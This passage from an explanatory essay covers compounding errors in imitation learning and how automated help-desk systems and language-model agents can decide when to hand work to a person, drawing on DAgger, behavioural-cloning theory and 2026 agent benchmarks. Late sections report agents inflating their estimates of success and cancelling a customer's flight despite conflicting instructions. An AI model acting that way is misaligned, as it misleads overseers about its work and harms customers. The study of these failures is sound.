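Without recovery, a task ten times as long produces about seventy times as many wrong steps. Lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the 37 wrong steps to about 5. Many real tasks fall between the two columns. In an example by Kääriäinen, the system predicts a sequence in which each item depends on the one before, and a second mistake cancels the first. His formula gives about 29 wrong steps out of 100 at a 1% error rate.

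Ross and Bagnell turned this into a general limit in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let $T$ be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ does the whole task. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. If $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's own situations, then

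$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

If a system makes mistakes at a rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's path, it makes about $T\epsilon$ of them over a task of $T$ steps. Each mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the extra cost is at most $T \times T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 100, which allows every step to be wrong. Ross and colleagues note that the limit is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

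More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person's driving. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The program's driving did not improve as they added more of the person's laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back to the middle of the track after drifting towards the edge.

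### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

DAgger, the training loop in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches, collects these missing examples. This is the algorithm in full:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form a mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner acts otherwise.
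3. Run the mixed policy on the task, for $T$ steps at a time.
4. For every situation $s$ that came up, record the expert's action $\pi^*(s)$, even if the learner chose the action at the time.
5. Add these pairs to $D$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on everything in $D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever policy did best on held-out data.

Ross and colleagues usually set $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is ordinary behavioural cloning. In the simplest version, the learner takes every action from the second round on, and they found that this often works best. In Super Mario Bros., however, halving the expert's share of the actions each round did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. They suggest that the early learners often got stuck at the same obstacle and filled the dataset with near-identical situations, and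 that an occasional expert action freed them.

DAgger comes with a better limit on the extra cost. It depends on a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. After roughly $uT$ rounds (ignoring logarithms, and assuming unlimited runs in each round), at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

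where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected over the rounds. The term $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the middle term is 1 if $u = 1$ and 5 if $u = 5$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is 100 and the term is 100, the same as for plain cloning.

So DAgger helps when a competent person could recover from the mistake. On the help desk, an employee can cancel a replacement the system ordered by accident, but she probably can't get back a refund paid to a fraudster. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ can also be higher than the original $\epsilon$, because one policy now has to handle a wider range of situations. If the policy is too simple to handle them, more rounds will not fix the problem.

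In the kart task, the learner received one lap of corrections per round, about 1,000 situations. After five rounds it almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes many policies at random, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger helped less on a handwriting task, in which the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. It got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% when the program was trained with the previous letter always correct. Ross and colleagues point out that the program's own guesses affect only a small part of what it sees next in this task, so there is less drift to correct.

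DAgger needs many labels from the expert, and they can be hard to give. The kart learner needed about 15,000, or roughly 50 minutes of steering at five decisions a second. The Mario learner received 100,000, but these took no human time because the expert was a planning program with access to the game's full internal state. If the number of rounds has to grow with the length of the task, and every round includes at least one full run, the total number of labels grows roughly with the square of the length. The expert also has to judge what she would do while she isn't in control, which is awkward for steering but easier for choosing the next screen in an order system.

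The learner also has to make mistakes to learn how to recover from them. When a kart falls off the track, the game puts it back. On a live help desk, the learner's mistakes would affect real customers unless an employee checked each action before it took effect.

This affects the loop in which people handle the requests the system defers. If the system defers a request at the start, the employee begins with a clean case, and her trace shows the kind of path already in the record. The new traces show recovery only if the system hands over partway through, after something has gone wrong, or if someone reviews the cases it completed and marks what it should have done. A help desk that saves only the requests deferred at the start is therefore doing something closer to repeated behavioural cloning than to DAgger, with harder requests each time.

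Robotics researchers still use DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard way to reduce compounding errors and uses a variant, HG-DAgger, in its tests. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it starts to go wrong, instead of labeling every step.

### When the penalty for length disappears

For more than a decade, the quadratic limit was the standard argument that plain cloning is unsuitable for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this argument depends on how the training program measures errors. The older analysis assumed that the program counts disagreements, scoring each step as either right or wrong. The 2024 paper instead analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the penalty of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ that practitioners already use, including to train language models to predict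 text.

Suppose a task earns a total payoff between 0 and $R$, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. The training program chooses from a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With $n$ recorded tasks, the copy's shortfall is limited, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

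(Here $J$ is a payoff, so higher is better.) This limit does not depend on the number of steps in the task, whereas the earlier limit for cloning was larger by a factor of about that number. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, and a request scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,400 recorded requests, the system's success rate would be at most 10 percentage points below the employee's, with 95% confidence. With 14,000, it would be at most 1 point below.

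The proof considers each request as a whole. Let $q$ be the chance that the copy and the employee choose differently at least once during a request. Until they first differ, they are in the same situations, so $q$ is the same whichever of them is acting. Her records are therefore enough to estimate $q$, even though they contain none of the situations that follow a mistake. The copy loses at most $R$ on a request where they differ, so its average loss is at most $qR$. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because its penalties for the steps of a request add up to a penalty on the whole sequence of choices, and minimising it makes $q$ shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

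This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which held the error rate fixed while the task grew longer. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, $q$ is 63%, and such a copy could still do very badly. But a recording of a longer task also contains more examples of the same policy, and Foster and colleagues showed that, with the right loss, these extra examples can offset the longer chain of steps.

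Their result needs four conditions, and each one could fail on a help desk.

The candidate policies must include the expert's own policy, a condition called *realizability*. If the employee relies on something that the recorder misses, such as a colleague's remark about a flooded depot, no policy based only on the record is the same as hers. Foster and colleagues also give guarantees for cases where no candidate matches the expert exactly, but leave a thorough study of those cases for later work.

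One set of parameters must cover all the steps, as in today's language models. If the program learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so quickly with length that the old quadratic penalty can return. DAgger can still do better than cloning in that case.

The expert must be consistent, but real employees are not perfectly consistent. If they respond to identical situations in different ways, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes about four times as many. When every step counts towards the payoff, the number of recordings needed in the worst case again grows with the square of the task's length.

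The total payoff must also stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn or lose a point, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length. This matches DAgger when $u$ is small. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method that questions the expert can improve on this.

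Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained copies of two expert programs, one that walks a simulated robot and one that plays an Atari game, and varied how long each copy had to keep going. The robot copies fell short of their expert by the same amount at every length, and the game copies fell short by slightly less at greater lengths. In simplified tests of text generation, the results also depended little on length, though less clearly. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so these experiments do not test what happens when the expert is a person whose reasons are partly missing from the record.

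### When the penalty grows exponentially

A year later, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a result that seems to point the other way. They studied tasks in which an action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of a choice from a list. They constructed a family of such tasks that look easy. The expert is smooth and consistent, and the system is stable, which means that the effect of any small disturbance quickly dies away. A copy trained on $n$ recordings can have a small average error $\epsilon_n$ in the expert's situations. But for any learning method that returns a smooth policy with simple or no randomness, the family includes a task in which the error over $H$ steps of acting alone is at least

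$$C \cdot \min\left\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; \text{a fixed ceiling}\right\}.$$

$1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200 steps. The ceiling depends on how sharply the policy can change from one situation to the next. The result covers every way of training the policy in which the learner cannot try things out or ask further questions, including offline methods that are given the score for each action.

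This can happen even in a stable system. In a simplified version, a single number, $d$, is the vehicle's distance from its line. In system A, the next distance is $0.5d + c$, where $c$ is the driver's correction. In system B, the steering works in reverse, so the next distance is $0.5d - c$. With no correction, the distance halves at every step in both systems. The expert in system A uses the correction $c = -0.6d$, which makes the next distance $-0.1d$, so the vehicle returns to the line very quickly. The same rule in system B makes the next distance $1.1d$, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to more than a metre after 50 steps.

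A learner with only recordings may not be able to tell which of the two systems it is in, because the expert stays so close to the line that the recordings hardly show what happens away from it. In the full construction, doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not match the expert's recorded actions. Any smooth policy that does match them is unstable in one of the two systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this kind of task, and an ordinary clone's errors grew substantially over time. Leaving the controls alone or moving them at random caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both ended up doing better than all the learned policies. The task was built to be hard, so we can't infer from it how often real tasks are like this.

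### Why both results are true

The two results differ on whether an exact copy is possible. A help-desk employee chooses from a limited number of buttons, and a copy can choose exactly the same one. With enough recordings, it will do so at every step of most requests, and Foster and colleagues' argument about the first difference applies. But if an expert steers at 3.00 degrees, a copy may choose 3.01 and will almost never match exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner's average error on such actions can be arbitrarily close to zero while its actions still differ from the expert's almost everywhere. The chance $q$ of a difference at some point is then close to 100% from the first step, so the limit $qR$ is uninformative. The copy's success depends instead on whether its tiny differences shrink or grow, which depends on how the system responds outside the recorded situations.

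Rounding the steering angle to one of, say, 100 values does not solve the problem, because the small rounding error can grow in the same way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reconciles the two results on similar grounds. It notes that compounding error appears less harmful when actions are discrete, and that a copy cannot get as close to a continuous, consistent expert as Foster and colleagues require.

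Foster and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on the loss under favourable conditions, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem shows how badly a copy can do in a task chosen to be difficult. Many tasks with continuous actions are easier than that one. For example, the simulated walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but the copies trained to control it did not get worse as the task got longer.

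The kart experiment from 2010 fits this account too. Steering was continuous, and the learner was a simple linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel picture, which probably couldn't reproduce the person's steering exactly. Both put the experiment outside Foster and colleagues' conditions, which would explain why corrections helped but extra laps did not.

Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to escape the exponential penalty. One is *action chunking*, in which the system chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before looking again. In their simulation, a diffusion policy, which randomises in a more complex way, did better than the ordinary clone, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* gives the usual explanation that a robot making fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift. Another way is to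 collect more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works well if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. This may explain why Bain and Sammut found that training in noisy conditions made flight clones somewhat more robust. If the system is unstable when left alone, like a pole on a cart, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out the exponential penalty.

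Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for office work, where actions are mostly clicks, menu choices and words, than for flying or driving. It still depends on the record including the information employees used to make their decisions, and on employees deciding consistently.

### Long tasks for language-model agents

The most relevant recent evidence on office work comes from language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or clicking on a page. Most learn partly by reinforcement learning, so imitation alone doesn't explain their failures, but the effect of task length is easy to see.

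*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that builds tasks of increasing length in several domains, and analysed more than 3,100 runs by several families of models. As the tasks got longer, the runs failed more often and two kinds of failure became dominant: agents divided the task into the wrong sub-tasks, and they lost track of earlier information or instructions as the text they had to work with grew. An early planning mistake affected later actions, much as the late turn does in the simulated aircraft. The paper recommends checking and repairing the plan during the task. It also concludes that more capable models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, though this is a forecast based on one benchmark.

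If each step had the same independent chance of error, a shop could measure the error rate on short requests and calculate how the system would do on long ones. At 1% per step, 90% of ten-step requests would be error-free, but only 37% of hundred-step requests would be. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, treats this calculation as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. The evidence it reviews suggests that outcomes are *bimodal*, meaning that a run tends to go either well or very badly. A shop might find that the system handles 95 of 100 long requests as well as an employee would but makes serious mistakes on the other five, such as refunding the wrong people. An average score would make the system look slightly worse than the employees. Sending those five requests to a person would solve most of the problem, but according to the survey, researchers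 can't yet reliably predict what makes a run go wrong.

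## How a system can know when to ask a person

A shop can send an employee the requests its system would get wrong only if something identifies them in time. Under Premise 3, the system does this itself. The usual method is a *threshold*. For each request $x$, the system computes a score $c(x)$, often its own estimate of the chance that it will get the request right. It handles the request if $c(x)$ is at least a fixed number $\tau$, and otherwise defers it to an employee.

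### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the system handles 700 of the 1,000 daily requests at the current threshold and gets 2% of them wrong. Employees handle the 300 harder ones and get 5% wrong. The manager then lowers the threshold, and the system takes 200 more requests and gets 15% of those wrong.

| Requests the system takes | Its errors | Employees' errors | Total | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
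| 700 | 14 | 15 | 29 | 97.1% |
| 900 | 44 | 5 | 49 | 95.1% |

Accuracy falls by only two points, which is easy to overlook in a monthly report, but about 70% more customers get a wrong answer. The shop may also be slow to notice, because employees no longer see the requests where the new errors occur.

Employees would have made 10 errors on those 200 requests, and the system makes 30. The shop therefore accepts one extra error for every ten requests its employees no longer handle. More generally, let $g(x)$ and $f(x)$ be the chances that the system and an employee get request $x$ wrong. If an error costs $L$ and an employee's time on the request costs $h$, deferring is worthwhile when

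$$L\,[g(x) - f(x)] > h.$$

The difference is 0.10 in the example, so the lower threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer costs the shop less than ten times as much as having an employee handle a request.

A threshold works well only if the score *ranks* requests correctly, giving lower scores to the ones the system is more likely to get wrong. It helps if the score is also *calibrated*, meaning that the system is right on about 90% of the requests it scores at 90%. A manager can correct poor calibration by having employees recheck a sample of finished requests and measuring the true error rate at each score, but this does not fix a score that ranks badly. Suppose the system would make 84 errors if it handled all 1,000 requests, 40 of them on the hardest 100. If it kept 700 requests and its scores were no better than random, it would make about 59 errors on them, compared with 14 if it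 kept the easiest 700.

### Predicting the system's own errors

A system can use a second model to decide when to ask for help. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a neural network to steer a simulated racing car from camera images by copying an expert, in this case a rule-based driving program with access to the simulator's full state. They also trained a "safety policy" to predict from the same image whether the network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The safety policy learns from images for which both steering angles are known. Once trained, it makes its predictions without consulting the expert, who takes over the steering only when the predicted difference is large.

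SafeDAgger modifies DAgger in two ways. The expert drives whenever the safety policy raises a flag, and only the flagged situations go into the training data, so the expert has far fewer to label. Because the expert takes over partway through a drive, these situations can include recoveries from mistakes. Both models are then retrained, and the cycle repeats. The cars crashed less often than with ordinary DAgger, and the expert's share of the driving fell from round to round even though the threshold stayed the same. This is the handover described in premise 4, but it happened in a simulator, with a program as the expert instead of a person.

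Zhang and Cho argue that predicting an error can be easier than avoiding it. Their predictor, the safety policy, may only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. On a help desk, a predictor could learn that messages mentioning a lawyer tend to go badly without learning how to answer them. But the predictor is also a learned model with limited experience. Zhang and Cho gave it separate training examples and expected it to cope better with unfamiliar situations than the copy. However, its initial examples also came from the expert's driving, so at first neither model had seen what happens after a serious mistake.

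A predictor that raises a flag every few seconds would also be exhausting to work with. *Introducing Long Horizon Augmented Workflows* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) points out that each question interrupts the task, causes a delay and makes the person switch attention. One remedy is to group the questions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a method by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking when the predicted error rises above one threshold and stops only when it falls below a lower one. The expert answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

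### Disagreement between several copies

A shop could also train five copies on different samples of the same records and pass a request to a person when the copies choose different actions. All five will have seen many forgotten-password requests and will agree on what to do. They will have seen few examples of a rare request, so they are more likely to disagree. Menda and colleagues (2019) combined this rule with a check on how far the copy's action was from the expert's, and according to Cohen and colleagues, this made the system more robust.

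Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies trained on the same records share the same gaps. Five driving systems that had all learned to brake only when the dashboard light comes on would agree at every step, even when they all failed to brake for a pedestrian.

### Choosing the most useful questions

A learner can also choose its questions during training. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, studied a setting in which the learner picks individual situations and the expert says what to do in each. The obvious strategy of asking about the situations where the learner is least certain produces many useless questions. For example, a learner trying to balance a bicycle may ask what to do when the bicycle is already certain to fall. No answer would help, and a human expert would soon lose patience with such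 questions.

The method runs the current policy in a simulator, chooses questions only from the situations it reaches, retrains the policy and repeats. Choosing questions could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If a perfect rule exists among the candidates, a learner that receives examples passively needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, while a learner that picks its questions can sometimes manage with a number proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% would then take about three times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many. The practical version of the method did well against several alternatives in four test tasks, but it requires a simulator, which few help desks have.

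Judah and colleagues also tested an earlier rule that pauses when the learner is uncertain and sets its own threshold, and found that the automatic threshold did not always work well. *A New Framework for Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning* (Hsu, 2019) adds that uncertainty is hard to estimate in complex situations, and that learners that rely on it tend to ask about outliers and near-identical situations. Hsu suggests setting the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the learner's actions, such as the 5% least like the expert's, falls below it. This avoids guessing a threshold, but if the help desk kept resetting its threshold this way, the human share would stay near 5% however good the system became.

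Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, use a threshold that moves as evidence accumulates. For each situation $x$, they calculate the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely actions. They also calculate $\Delta(x)$, the furthest that any model still compatible with the expert's past answers departs from the current one on $x$. In the simplest version, the learner asks if

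$$\text{margin}(x) \le 2\Delta(x).$$

Suppose the system gives a replacement a probability of 0.7 and a refund 0.2, so the margin is 0.5. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, no compatible model would reverse the choice, so the system acts. If $\Delta$ is 0.3, a compatible model might, so the system asks. Each answer rules out some models, so $\Delta$ tends to shrink and the system asks less often. Requests that the employee herself finds hard to decide have small margins, so they take the most answers to settle.

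This method also allows for an expert who makes slips. Sekhari and colleagues prove that if a learner has only recordings of such an expert, the number it needs to work out what the expert would do without the slips can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Asking the expert questions avoids this growth. In a pole-balancing test, their algorithm did as well as methods that ask about everything, with significantly fewer questions.

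### A rule that stays within what every leading candidate would do

Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that the task restarts, as the kart game does after a fall. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients, where nobody can reset a client relationship that the system has damaged. They sought a rule for when to ask in a world that never restarts, where the system begins with no knowledge of that world and training never ends.

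The system begins with a list of policies the employee might be following, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever she acts, the system multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy assigned to her action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It learns nothing about her from steps in which it acts alone.

The system then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a candidate if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first three stay. The fourth is dropped because it would need a weight of at least 0.1.

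The next part is the paper's main idea. For each action $a$, the system takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it:

$$\pi_{\text{system}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leaders}} \pi'(a).$$

Because these are minimums, they usually add up to less than 1. The system asks the demonstrator with the probability that is left over:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{system}}(a).$$

Here is how it might work on an ordinary parcel complaint.

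| | Replace | Refund | Phone the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Candidate B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Candidate C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| System acts alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.8, so the system asks the employee 20% of the time. Now suppose the parcel leaked a chemical. Candidate A still favours a replacement (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), but B favours a phone call (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and C a refund (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The minimums are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2, so the system asks 80% of the time.

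As long as the employee's true policy is among the leading candidates, the system is never more likely to take a given action on its own than she would be to take it. If she never refunds an order without checking the address, neither does the system. Variation in her choices is not in itself a reason to ask. If every leading candidate refunds half of the orders of a certain kind and replaces the other half, the system does the same without asking.

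### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem limits the asking. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of possible actions and $w$ the weight that the true policy had at the start. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so $\theta_t$ has to approach zero, but the questions may never stop. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, and the system would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. The human share would fall from 2% to 0.2% while the number of questions kept growing. The theorem also allows an uneven decline, since an unfamiliar kind of request can raise $\theta_t$ for a time.

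This is perhaps the closest result in the literature to a proof that the human share can shrink towards zero, and it comes with a guarantee about quality. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the true policy is always among the leaders. If $w$ is one in a thousand and $\alpha$ is one in a million, that probability is at least 99.9%. As long as the true policy stays among the leaders, the system's own choices converge on the employee's.

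Another theorem concerns rare disasters, such as sending a customer's home address to a stranger. Suppose such an event would have probability $p$ over $t$ steps if the employee did everything. With the system in charge and the true policy among the leaders, the probability is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}\right)^3},$$

where $s$ is the right-hand side of the first theorem. (The exact formula subtracts a smaller term inside the brackets.) This falls to zero as $p$ does. Cohen and colleagues wanted a result of this kind because people keep truly devastating events very unlikely, and a rise from one in a billion to 1% is far worse than a rise from 1% to 2%. Other guarantees set a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be and so miss the difference.

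The limits are very loose, though. With 100 steps and an $s$ of one billion, which is modest for this formula, the second limit drops below 100% only when $p$ is smaller than about $e^{-21{,}500}$. It is useful for things the employee would essentially never do, but not for an accident that she would cause once in a million requests.

A system can do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency assistant who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with fixed probabilities that she couldn't write down. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The system had about half a million candidate policies and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions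 per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of the real requests. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the first theorem's limit for this example is greater than $10^{50}$.

### Objections to the rule

The results assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, the same realizability condition that Foster and colleagues needed for cloning. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope that a close approximation would be nearly as safe, but they haven't proved it. If the true policy is missing, the leading candidates can all agree on the wrong action, and the system then acts without asking.

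In theory, a long enough list of candidates would fix this. The paper suggests using every program that runs in linear time and giving shorter programs more weight. The rule is then computable, but a program that imitates an employee would be very long, so its starting weight $w$ would be tiny. Since $\alpha$ has to be even smaller, the limit on questions grows with roughly the fourth power of $1/w$. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator do all the work at first, which could raise the true policy's weight quickly if the candidates make clearly different predictions.

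Computation is a serious obstacle even when the list of candidates is finite. The travel agency's half a million candidates were manageable because each consisted of 12 numbers that the program could track one at a time. A large language model has billions of parameters, and training produces one setting of them, without a list of alternatives or how much weight each should get. A few separately trained copies are a crude substitute for that list, and the theorems do not cover them.

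The designer also must choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating $w$. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller reduces the risk of losing the true policy tenfold but raises the limit on the number of questions a thousandfold.

The results about how events unfold also require that the world react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This could fail on a help desk where customers know when they are dealing with software and some try to trick it. Because the whole scheme copies the employee, it is only as careful as she is.

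### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar requests

Most deployed systems use a much simpler signal, the model's own confidence. This often works on requests like those in the training records but can fail badly on others.

Suppose a system decides whether to replace a late parcel using only $d$, the number of days it is late. The records cover parcels up to six days late, and employees usually replaced those more than three days late. Training might produce the formula

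$$P(\text{replace}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(d-3)}}.$$

When a parcel is four days late, the system is 88% confident. At 40 days, its confidence is almost 100%, although no parcel in the records was nearly that late. An employee would wonder why the customer had waited so long and check whether they had already received a refund. The system's confidence depends on how far a request is from the line between the two recorded answers, so it can be highest for the most unusual requests. Checking its calibration on old requests wouldn't reveal this problem, because none of them were like this one.

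An agent that carries out a long task often produces no single number to compare with a threshold, so developers ask the model to estimate its chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. For each of three models, one copy wrote the code and another reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

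| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance that a success scores higher than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column. The poor ranking is a worse problem than the inflated averages, which a manager can correct by rescaling. Estimates made before any work started ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Confidence often fell as work went on, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a shop that sent a person only the tasks rated below 70% would have missed most of the failures.

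Agreement between models was no more reliable. When each model predicted success or failure before starting, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced high estimates on failed tasks from 72% under ordinary review to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, and simple rescaling produced better-calibrated numbers. For the other two models, estimates fell more on the failures, as they should, but the difference was not statistically significant.

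*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate for all three methods it tested. It takes a more positive view of using the scores to rank cases, provided they are recalibrated before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### Whether language-model agents ask

Other tests skip the confidence score and check whether agents stop or ask when they should. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or confused several details in each, usually three to five. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing detail only if the question was about it. An agent could not pass without resolving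 every gap. These are the results for the database tasks:

| Model | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

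On the programming tasks, the models passed 67% to 85% when given all the details and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. The drop in pass rates somewhat exaggerates the problem, since an agent that resolves three gaps out of four still fails the task. But even the best model missed more than a third of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, and it resolved only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Most of the gaps became visible only after work had begun. A help desk that scores each request as it arrives and applies a threshold would miss problems like these, however good the score was.

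In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also measured the opposite error. They built 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version was fine and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that made it wrong to go ahead. An agent has to get both versions right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks that were fine and correctly held back on 59.1% of the others.

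A model that completed the sound version of a task was no more likely to stop on the altered version and, if anything, slightly less likely. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved mostly by stopping more reliably, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at the tasks and worse at stopping. The models were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. Seven of them cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the warning sign from one of its tools.

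Some models ask far more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models 100 times each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, by which time a help-desk system might already have issued a refund. In October 2026, *AM-Bench* reported that agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear, and *CONTRA* noted that coding agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

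Anthropic's data on real use looks better. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. This shows that agents do ask in ordinary work, but not whether they ask at the right moments. The benchmarks do test whether agents ask when they should, but their designers put a gap in every task, or in half of them, so the failure rates would be lower on a help desk where most requests are complete. The newest models that Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

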